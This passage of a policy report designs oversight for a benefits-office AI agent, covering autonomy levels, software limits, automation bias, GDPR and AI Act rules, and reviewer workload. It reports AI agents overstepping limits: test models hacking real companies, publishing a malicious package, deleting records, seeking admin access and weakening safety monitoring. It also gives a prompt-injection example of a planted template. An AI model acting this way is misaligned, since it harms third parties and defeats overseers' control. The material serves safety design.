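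Delegation, by contrast, raises autonomy, because a specialised agent takes over a subtask that a person used to do and the main agent uses the result without asking anyone. Safin and Balta warn that this makes mistakes harder to attribute. IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured data instead of free text, so that stray instructions are less likely to travel between them. The office's reading model fills in a fixed form, which serves this purpose as long as the form has no free-text fields.

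Fixed procedures suit work that always takes the same steps. IMDA advises organisations to build the sequence into the software, since a model may not follow a sequence given only in its instructions. OCBC, a Singapore bank, uses agents to draft memos on how private-banking clients acquired their wealth. Each agent extracts, drafts or checks, and only starts when a predefined workflow triggers it. People review the assessment of the financial documents and approve the memo. Fixed procedures handle unusual cases badly, so those cases need a person.

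A sandbox isolates the agent from other systems so that a malfunction can't spread. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. The office's reading model is a good candidate for sandboxing because it needs only the letter it is given.

### A document-sorting system that dropped its checkpoint

Safin and Balta describe a public-sector organisation that constantly receives PDFs, emails and receipts. Its system works out which unit should handle each item, summarises the item and emails it to that unit. The designers let the agent read case records through the existing interface and blocked every write operation that sorting and sending didn't need. They added one tool that converts documents to text and another that sends email, which raised the system from agency level 3 to level 4.

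One agent also summarises each item, and a second uses the summary and the output of conventional machine-learning classifiers to explain the proposed choice. The organisation therefore has a written reason for every item, including those that no person reviews.

The main question was whether an expert should approve each item before the system sent it. As the classifiers became more accurate, the designers expected so few misdirected items that they left this checkpoint out of the live system. Instead, the system escalates an item to an expert only if the classifier's confidence falls below a set threshold, and sends all others immediately. It runs at autonomy level 5 when confidence meets the threshold and level 4 when it doesn't.

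The decision seems reasonable, because a unit that receives the wrong item can forward it. But Safin and Balta don't report the accuracy, the confidence threshold or the share of items that experts still see, so readers can't use the example to judge how accurate a classifier needs to be. A classifier can also be confident and wrong, and those items skip the expert. An organisation that copies this design should have somebody check a random sample of the confident cases.

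Safin and Balta count the email as reversible, whereas IMDA lists sending communications among its examples of irreversible actions. The disagreement matters more for sensitive documents. A colleague who receives a receipt by mistake can forward it without harm, but forwarding a psychiatric report doesn't undo the fact that the colleague has read it. The benefits office could reasonably drop the checkpoint for bank statements and keep it for medical letters. It should restore the checkpoint whenever the vendor replaces the model, until new tests show that accuracy has held up.

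Another design question is who decides that a case needs a person. Safin and Balta define escalation as a pause that the agent itself initiates. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators make this decision rather than delegate it to the agent. The office can combine the two approaches if its designers write the minimum conditions for a stop into the software and let the agent add stops but never remove them.

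### Instructions and software limits

A model weighs an instruction against everything else in its context, including the documents it is reading. It may misunderstand the instruction or lose track of it in a long session. A permission check in software has neither weakness, and engineers can test it directly.

Four incidents at Anthropic show what can happen when a limit exists only in the prompt. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, according to an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026. In each test, the model had to find information hidden on a fictional target's machine. The prompts said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic's first report, in July, attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests.

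In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A third model, used only for internal research, stopped once it realised the systems were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode.

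Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Clear instructions are also worth writing, although they only made harm less likely. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

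Anthropic had asked the models to hack something and had switched off the safeguards it normally ships with them, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But agents can overreach in routine work too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee who asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated check caught the mismatch. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

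Software limits can also fail, and the incidents at Anthropic began with a limit that had failed. IMDA advises organisations to test their restrictions before launch by attempting the forbidden actions. In the benefits office, engineers should try to reach an outside website from the reading model's environment and to open another applicant's file through the letter-writing agent. They should repeat these tests after every significant change.

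Isolation doesn't help when the task requires a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions there. A designer who must allow a connection should restrict it to the few addresses the task needs.

Some limits are hard to express as rules. Ordinary code can stop the agent from writing to an applicant three times in a week, but it can't easily detect an insulting letter. IMDA accepts that a second model may be the better safeguard in such cases.

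### How much autonomy do people grant in practice?

The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has traditionally asked users before running a command. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allow practically any command.

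People seem to grant more autonomy as they gain experience. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites earlier Anthropic research in which new users let the agent approve everything roughly 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Part of this increase may come from cautious people giving up on the tool before they reach 750 sessions.

The AI newsletter Latent Space reports from the same research that about 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the benefits agent made ten tool calls for each application, it would make 2.5 million a year, and at that rate 20,000 of them would be irreversible. About half of the tool calls in the research were for software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version, but a benefits office can't restore money an applicant has spent.

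In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default in Claude Code for most of its subscription plans. The check reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In Anthropic's comparison of sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

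Staff may not keep the level of supervision chosen in a design review. If caseworkers can switch off a confirmation that slows them down, many eventually will. The office should set the maximum autonomy centrally and prevent individual users from raising it. Claude Code lets administrators fix the mode for a whole organisation, and a buyer can ask other vendors for the same control.

### Should any agent be fully autonomous?

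Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Safin and Balta summarise their case as being that the risks to people rise steadily with autonomy, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit. Compounding errors are a strong reason to agree. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). A person who checks the work halfway through can stop an early mistake from spoiling the rest.

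The argument for human involvement is weaker where the person adds little. Feng and colleagues point out that users may introduce errors if the material is too complex for them to follow. They also note that Mitchell and colleagues use "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably. The distinction matters because much of the danger comes from what an agent can change. For example, a fully autonomous agent that only reads legislation and posts summaries could mislead its readers, but it can't withdraw money from a bank account.

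The six cyber security agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is stricter in some ways, since it would apply even to a closely supervised agent. Their best argument is that nobody can yet estimate the risk properly, because security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. They present this as advice for now and recommend expanding access in phases as experience grows.

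If the benefits office followed the advice strictly, no agent could read a medical letter. That would protect applicants from one kind of harm but make them wait longer for a decision, and the agencies don't weigh that delay. Their guidance also requires human approval for high-impact actions, which suggests they expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk tasks.

Singapore's approach matches the limits to the risk of each task. Dayos's IT agent handles routine requests itself and stays away from the riskiest ones. For the 30% in between, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything happens. MSD is adding software that enforces its policies while agents run, and won't enable the higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place. An organisation that works this way can use agents straight away where mistakes do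 little harm. But the approach depends on sorting tasks correctly, and IMDA offers examples of it rather than evidence that it prevents harm.

Dayos's lowest tier would not transfer directly to a benefits office. In that tier, no engineer reviews requests beforehand, but the employee who asked for help confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. A benefits office can't rely on applicants to confirm their own payments, because they gain from an overpayment.

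Others argue that more capable models justify more autonomy. If people supervise an agent because it makes mistakes, they should supervise it less when it makes fewer. Safin and Balta accept that a task that needs approval with a weaker model may run unsupervised with a stronger one. Keeping the old checks would have caseworkers reviewing files with nothing wrong while difficult cases wait. Newer models may also take harmful actions less often. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

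But 30% is still a lot, and greater capability can make a failure worse. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, but getting one required a phone number that it couldn't find a way to pay for. A weaker model might have given up there, but Mythos 5 found a free, disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Better accuracy on the office's own files is a good reason to remove a check on reading bank statements, but not to add a payment tool, because accuracy tests reveal little about what the agent will do when it is blocked.

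### Levels for the benefits agent

| Step | Autonomy | Agency | Limits in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading papers | 5, but unclear files go to a caseworker | 1 | No tools, memory or network access; answers only in a fixed form |
| Requesting missing papers | 5 for standard letters | 4 | Approved templates, address on file, at most one letter a fortnight |
| Recommending approval | 4 | 4 | Can only save a pending recommendation |
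| Recommending refusal | 2 | 4 | Same, and the caseworker writes the reasons |
| Paying | None | None | Ordinary code pays after a caseworker's decision |

The reading model can run without supervision because it can't change anything, and a caseworker sees each case before any decision. A misread figure could still end up in a recommendation, so the office should compare a random sample of completed forms with the original papers. Checking fifty files a day at 3.6 minutes each would take three hours, or 5% of the caseworkers' review time. If the model misread 2% of files, the check would find about one misread file a day.

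Requesting papers would count as level 5 on a strict reading, because nobody can unsend a letter. The office can keep it at level 4 by making sure a mistaken letter has no lasting effect. The letter should say that the applicant can ignore it if they have already sent the paper, and no claim should close automatically because a reply is late. The tool can fill in the name and address, so the agent needs only the list of missing documents.

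This step probably deserves the most autonomy for another reason. Safin and Balta point out that automating a step speeds up the whole process only if that step is the bottleneck. If applicants typically take two weeks to supply a missing bank statement, asking for it on the first day will help them more than a faster recommendation at the end.

Recommendations need more supervision, and refusals need more than approvals. For an approval, the agent can prepare the case and wait for a caseworker to accept it. A wrongful refusal could leave a family without income, and in the earlier calculation a check on refusals was worth its cost at any error rate above 0.1%. For refusals, the agent should gather the evidence for and against the claim, and the caseworker should decide and write the reasons.

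The agent shouldn't pay anyone. Once a caseworker has approved a claim, the amount follows from fixed rules that ordinary code can apply, so a payment tool would add risk and save no work. If the office later wanted the agent to prepare payments, it could copy Terminal 3's per-run ceiling and stage every payment, but it should put the change through a new design review.

The office should start below these levels and work towards them. In the first few weeks, caseworkers could approve every letter, and the agent could handle only claims without medical evidence. The office would then raise the level for one step at a time, once the measured error rate was low enough for that step, and lower it again if the rate rose or the vendor changed the model.

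## Where must a person decide, and will that check work?

The plan for the benefits agent has a caseworker accept every approval and write the reasons for every refusal. But the ten caseworkers together have only 60 hours a day for 1,000 applications. The design review must therefore settle which decisions most need a person and whether that person has a realistic chance of catching a mistake.

### Severity, reversibility and whether anyone can check

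A step needs a person more if a mistake would do serious harm and the office couldn't easily undo it. A third factor, which is easier to overlook, is whether anybody could realistically check the agent's work. According to IMDA, Dayos used these three factors to sort its IT requests into tiers.

| Share of requests | Examples | Severity and reversibility | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Low, fully reversible | The employee who asked confirms the fix, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
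| 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Moderate, partly reversible | An engineer reads the agent's diagnosis and approves its proposed fix |
| 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | High, hard to reverse | People do all the work |

An approval step makes sense in the middle tier because an engineer can read a short diagnosis and judge it. If an agent made hundreds of linked changes a minute, nobody could follow them, so requiring approval would not provide a real check. A severe action that nobody can check should stay with people. The tiers also need exact definitions. Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier and permission changes in the highest, and another company could easily confuse the two.

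Unusual behaviour can justify a stop even at a step that normally needs none. IMDA's examples include an agent that opens a database unrelated to its work and one that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. The benefits office could stop any claim where the agent's income figure is less than half of last year's.

Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) suggests thinking of an AI system as a very new, very junior colleague. A manager would decide when that colleague should stop and check, and what evidence they should bring to show they were on track. The comparison helps in deciding what evidence a caseworker needs, but it understates the workload, because an AI system can produce 1,000 recommendations a day, far more than a junior colleague would.

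In the benefits office, a refusal needs a person on all three points, provided that the caseworker has enough time to read the file.

### What the law reserves for people

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision on a benefit claim has such effects. Adding a caseworker at the end of the process doesn't necessarily take the decision outside the article. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A caseworker who clicks "accept" without opening the file would probably not meet that standard.

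The EU Court of Justice extended the reach of Article 22 in December 2023. A bank had refused somebody a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise Article 22 might apply to neither company. The case involved two organisations, so it doesn't settle how the rule works inside one office. But if caseworkers follow the agent in nearly every case, an applicant could argue that the agent's recommendation was the real decision.

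Article 22 has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Consent is a weak basis for a benefits office, because people who need the money can hardly refuse, so a specific law is safer. German social law, for example, lets an authority fully automate a decision unless something about the case calls for an official to handle it. The rules are stricter for health data, which an automated decision may use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

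Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to the benefits agent from December 2027, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state". Because the office is the provider of its own agent, it has to build all of this itself. The article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except that two people must separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems.

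Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. The benefits office illustrates their point about context, because a caseworker who knows about automation bias may still have only 3.6 minutes for a medical file.

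Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is more specific about which decisions need a person. It has covered federal departments since 2019 and applies both to systems that help officials decide and to those that decide alone. Departments rate each system from level I, where the effects are brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are irreversible and perpetual. A system may decide alone at levels I and II. At levels III and IV, people must be involved at specific points and make the final decision. A refusal that leaves a family without income for months would probably count as level III, where the effects are ongoing and difficult to reverse. The directive doesn't specify how much time the person needs.

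### Four ways to involve a person

| Control | When a person acts | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Always, before a fixed step | Decisions that need a person whatever the agent recommends | Attention fades when nearly every case is fine |
| Escalation | Before an action, if the case looks uncertain | Work that is mostly easy, with some hard cases | Confident mistakes go through |
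| Sampling afterwards | After the action, on a random selection | Reversible actions, and measuring the error rate | The mistake has already happened |
| Stop control | At any time | Faults that affect many cases at once | It does nothing until somebody notices the fault |

Safin and Balta recommend a checkpoint when designers know in advance that a step needs oversight, and escalation when the agent's reliability varies from case to case. A checkpoint is easier to audit because it always happens at the same place. For example, an auditor can look for refusals without a caseworker's name on them. Escalation saves time, but staff lose trust in the system if the stops are too frequent or too vague. Both need a rule for when nobody is available. IMDA advises denying the action by default, so that a payment can't go out without approval while the supervisor is away.

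In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He compares advanced models to powerful insiders, who can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control without being malicious. He therefore wants the controls to sit outside the model, and no model to check its own work. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) reports that he also told companies not to rely only on model makers' assurances. His post sets out principles but offers no evidence on how well stop controls work.

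An accident at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012 suggests what can go wrong without a stop control. A faulty software update set off more than 4 million unintended trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Staff didn't know which part of the system was at fault, and they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working correctly. A stop control is therefore much more useful if staff have practised with it and don't need to diagnose the fault first.

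In the benefits office, any caseworker should be able to pause the agent, but only a manager should be able to restart it. The designers also have to define a safe state, in which the agent holds unsent letters, leaves its recommendations pending and passes new claims to a manual queue. Without that queue, staff might hesitate to pause the agent because applicants would go unpaid.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

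Psychologists have studied for decades whether people catch the mistakes of automated systems, and the results are mostly discouraging. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65% of responses followed it, although the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told the students the gauges were fully reliable.

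Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI system's errors, but they still miss many. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

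Training people in how AI works does not reliably make them catch its mistakes. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of such training. Doctors whose AI advice included deliberate mistakes in some cases scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice included none.

People may defer to advice whether it comes from an algorithm or a person. In three experiments published in 2023, one of them with Dutch civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no sign that participants followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. If that holds in the benefits office, asking a second caseworker to confirm a colleague's decision might not catch many more errors than asking the colleague to confirm the agent's decision.

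The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better.

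In one of the experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time, an AI system 73%, and the two together 69%, so the people changed some of the system's correct answers to wrong ones. In another, which used photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI system 73% and the two together 90%. People who knew the subject could apparently tell when to ignore the system. Most of the experiments predate today's models, which are better than people at more tasks, so adding a person may now lower accuracy more often.

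A large trial since then, Sweden's MASAI, is more encouraging. AI software gave each mammogram a risk score, and two radiologists read the high-risk images while one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image. In cancer detection results published in 2025, covering nearly 106,000 women, radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group with 44% fewer readings, and the false positive rate hardly changed. Radiologists also saw the software's marks on suspicious areas, so better allocation of their time may not explain the whole gain. Still, this is the best evidence that software can direct people's attention to the cases that need it. But mammography has decades of labelled images, which a benefits office doesn't have.

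### Approval prompts for agents

Coding agents have produced a lot of data on human approval because they may ask for it dozens of times a day. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the contrast suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to a series of small steps. A caseworker would probably do better with one complete recommendation than with ten separate requests to approve parts of it.

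Anthropic tested people's attention with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

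The testers refused only six commands that the automated check had allowed, about 5% of what it missed. Requiring both checks would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, a gain of about half a percentage point in the share stopped. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check its default, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Even so, the gap between the testers and the automated check is too wide for these factors to explain easily.

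The widely repeated claim that people miss about a third of risky commands appears to come from a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure, making 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 runs. The average player missed a third of the threats. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

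The players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk, but 35% of those that read files outside the task, such as stored passwords. The command they missed most often had a harmless name but ran a hidden script. They approved it 65% of the time, even though they could see in the log just above the request that the script would send data to an outside address. A caseworker who reads only "income confirmed, recommend approval" could make the same mistake if the bank statement that contradicts it is one click away.

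People missed a third of the threats in the game and 86% of them in Anthropic's study. The commands differed, but threats were also much rarer in the study. About 34% of the game's commands were threats, and the players knew to look for them. Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect in 2005. Volunteers searching images for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. If the benefits agent is right 96% of the time, its caseworkers will be more like Anthropic's testers than the game's players.

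*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, also notes that users who tire of frequent requests often approve everything blindly or let the agent run unchecked. Players of the browser game blocked a harmless change to an internal setting 59% of the time, and each false alarm like this gives people another reason to stop reading the requests.

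### MiDAS: 85% wrong alone, 44% wrong with people

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a rule-based system called MiDAS to find benefit fraud. The system compared claims with employers' records and sometimes spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that people no longer checked once their benefits had ended. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The agency demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

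The agency later reviewed its findings. Of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made without human involvement, 85% were wrong. News reports usually quote 93%, which comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated cases. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, the agency wrongly accused people in about 44,000 cases. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

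Human involvement may have prevented some false accusations, but the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. Staff still got almost 10,000 findings wrong. An official who sees only averaged earnings and an unanswered questionnaire has little reason to disagree with the system. The agency needed to use different evidence and stop presuming guilt, which adding reviewers would not have achieved.

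### Can a human check make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argued in 2022 that they have two problems. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, as the experiments on automation bias suggest. The second is that requiring oversight gives agencies a reason to adopt flawed systems, because the reviewer appears to have dealt with the risk. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. On this view, Michigan could have added a reviewer to every MiDAS case and called the system supervised, even if that only cut the error rate from 85% to 44%.

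Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal. Practitioners have made similar complaints. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes one expert who says too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

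Other scholars are more hopeful about human oversight. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price pointed out in 2023 that people in the loop can explain a decision, take responsibility for it or treat the applicant with dignity, as well as correct errors. Safin and Balta cite research in which people considered fully delegated AI decisions less fair than decisions in which a person stayed involved. These are good reasons to have a caseworker phone an applicant before refusing a claim, but they don't justify having one click through 100 files a day without ever meeting the applicants.

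Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that oversight can work, provided the overseer has the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to stay attentive, and the intention to do the job properly. Johann Laux has proposed institutions that oversee the overseers. Both replies are compatible with Green's demand for evidence in advance.

The disagreement is about whether an organisation can meet those conditions at a cost it will accept. Green has the better evidence on how oversight usually performs, but the mammography trial suggests that a careful design can do much better. Reviewers can apply Green's test on a small scale by not counting a human check as a safeguard until the office has measured how many mistakes the check catches.

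### How many errors can ten caseworkers catch?

Suppose a careful review takes 12 minutes. The ten caseworkers can then review 300 cases a day carefully, or all 1,000 in a hurry. Suppose also that the agent gets 4% of cases wrong, which is 40 errors a day. The number that remain after review is

40 × (1 − s × c)

where s is the share of the errors that fall among the reviewed cases, and c is the share of those that the caseworkers catch. The catch rates below are assumptions.

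| Plan | Errors among the reviewed cases | Share caught | Errors remaining each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried review of all 1,000 | 40 | 30% | 28 |
| Careful review of 300 flagged cases, with useful flags | 30 | 80% | 16 |
| Careful review of 300 flagged cases, with flags no better than chance | 12 | 80% | About 30 |
| Careful review of all 1,000 | 40 | 80% | 8 |

With useful flags, the same ten people let through 16 errors instead of 28. Careful review of 300 flagged cases catches more errors than hurried review of everything once those cases contain more than 37.5% of the errors, since 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3. That threshold is only modestly above the 30% that flags no better than chance would capture. But the office shouldn't assume the flags help, because useless flags would leave it slightly worse off than hurried review of everything.

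The 30% catch rate for hurried review may be too high. If caseworkers caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, about 35 errors would remain. The earlier break-even calculation assumed a 50% catch rate. At 30%, checking payments is worth the cost only if the agent gets more than 1.3% of them wrong, up from 0.8%.

Reviewing every case carefully would take 34 caseworkers a total of 200 hours a day. At €40 an hour, the extra 140 hours would cost €5,600 a day. This would catch eight more errors than the plan with useful flags, at €700 per error. Under the earlier assumptions, a wrong payment costs €600 and a wrongful refusal €5,000, so the office could justify more staff to check refusals, but probably not to check every approval.

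The model's own confidence is a poor basis for flagging files by itself. Better signs include two different models extracting different figures, a conflict with last year's claim, or a barely legible scan. The office can test these signs on old claims by ranking the files by them and counting how many of the agent's known errors fall in the top 30%. It should also check whose files get flagged, because if the flags mostly pick out foreign documents, applicants from abroad will wait longer than everyone else.

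By this calculation, ten people can't give every approval meaningful consideration, so the plan for the agent has to change. Suppose that on a typical day 150 claims look like refusals and 70 approvals depend on medical evidence. Caseworkers should decide all of these. They would then have time to review another 80 claims carefully, perhaps 50 flagged approvals and 30 chosen at random from the rest. The other 700 claims would be approvals that raise no flag and use no health data.

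If national law allows it, the office could approve those 700 automatically and be open about it. If the law requires a person to decide them, the office will need more caseworkers, a faster way to do a careful review, or a smaller role for the agent. It shouldn't ask caseworkers to accept 700 recommendations in bulk and call that a human decision. Reviewers need to ask the lawyers what the law requires before anyone builds the agent, since a better screen won't settle that question.

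The 30 daily random reviews also test whether the flags work. If the flags capture 75% of errors, about 1.4% of unflagged cases will be wrong. Caseworkers who catch 80% of errors will then find about seven errors in 20 working days, compared with about 19 if the flags are useless.

### What the check needs

A caseworker needs to see evidence that could contradict the agent. The screen should show each figure next to the part of the document it came from, along with any conflicting documents. IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that state the action's risk. Tencent's coding agent, for example, describes complex commands in plain language and mentions their side effects. This makes requests easier to read, but if the same model proposes an action and writes the description, one misunderstanding can affect both. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain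 what it did.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the advice. Participants liked these designs less. The benefits office could hide the agent's recommendation on likely refusals until the caseworker has recorded a view.

The software should limit each caseworker's queue to 30 cases a day, which is how many they can review at 12 minutes per case. If the agent flags 400 cases, the 100 beyond the team's capacity should wait until the next day, and managers should see the backlog. Otherwise caseworkers will go back to rushing reviews whenever the office gets busy.

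Caseworkers also need real authority to refuse a recommendation. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a written explanation, the design encourages them to accept. IMDA suggests a written justification for high-risk actions whether the reviewer approves or rejects them, which removes that difference. Managers shouldn't count rejections against a caseworker's productivity.

Planting test errors is the most direct way to measure whether the check works. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. The office could add three invented files with known mistakes to the queue each day, which would take 36 minutes, or 1% of the review time. After 20 working days it would have 60 results, enough to estimate a catch rate of 80% to within about ten percentage points. The tests also make errors more common, which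 might help caseworkers stay alert. The office should tell caseworkers about the tests, and the software must never issue a decision on an invented file.

Override rates are easier to track but harder to interpret. IMDA advises organisations to record how often people reject or change the agent's actions, how long they take, and which reviewers differ sharply from their colleagues. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, or that the agent is right. The office can estimate the expected rate. If 300 flagged cases contain 30 errors and caseworkers catch 80% of them, they should override about 8% of recommendations. If they override only 2%, either the flags are picking out too few errors or caseworkers are missing them, and the planted errors will help the office tell which.

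Caseworkers can only catch mistakes while they remember how to decide a claim themselves. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that this kind of skill can fade quickly. After the clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22% of procedures, down from 28%. Other changes at the clinics might explain part of the drop. As a precaution, each caseworker could decide a few claims a week from scratch, without seeing the agent's work. The benefits office would then also have people who could take over if someone pressed the stop button.

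Before launch, the office should set a minimum catch rate for the planted errors. On the assumptions above, if caseworkers catch fewer than 40% of the errors in the cases they review, careful review of flagged cases is no better than a hurried look at every case. If the catch rate falls close to 40%, the office should give the agent fewer kinds of claim to handle until the reviews improve.

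## How can a design be made hard to misuse?

The plan's checks so far mostly guard against honest mistakes. These occur more or less at random, so a caseworker who samples the files will find some of them. But someone trying to cheat the benefits office can keep submitting documents until one gets through, then repeat what worked. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, a person who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Designers therefore need to limit what an attacker gains by succeeding, as well as make success less likely.

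### Four kinds of misuser

A defence against one kind of misuser often does nothing against another, so it helps to list them separately.

| Misuser | Example in the benefits office | What the design must limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who plants instructions | A website offers a free template for a landlord's letter, with hidden text that tells the model to send the applicant's file elsewhere | What a document can cause the system to do |
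| User who wants a fraudulent result | An applicant uploads a forged bank statement | How much money depends on papers that nobody has verified |
| Insider who exceeds their authority | A caseworker looks up a neighbour's illness | What each person can reach through the agent |
| Compromised supplier | An attacker slips harmful code into an update of the software that converts PDFs to text | What each component can reach |

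The person who uploads a harmful document isn't always the attacker. Applicants who use the landlord template are victims, so penalties for dishonest applicants won't deter whoever wrote it. A defence against prompt injection won't detect a forged bank statement, because the statement contains no instructions.

### From the diagram to a threat model

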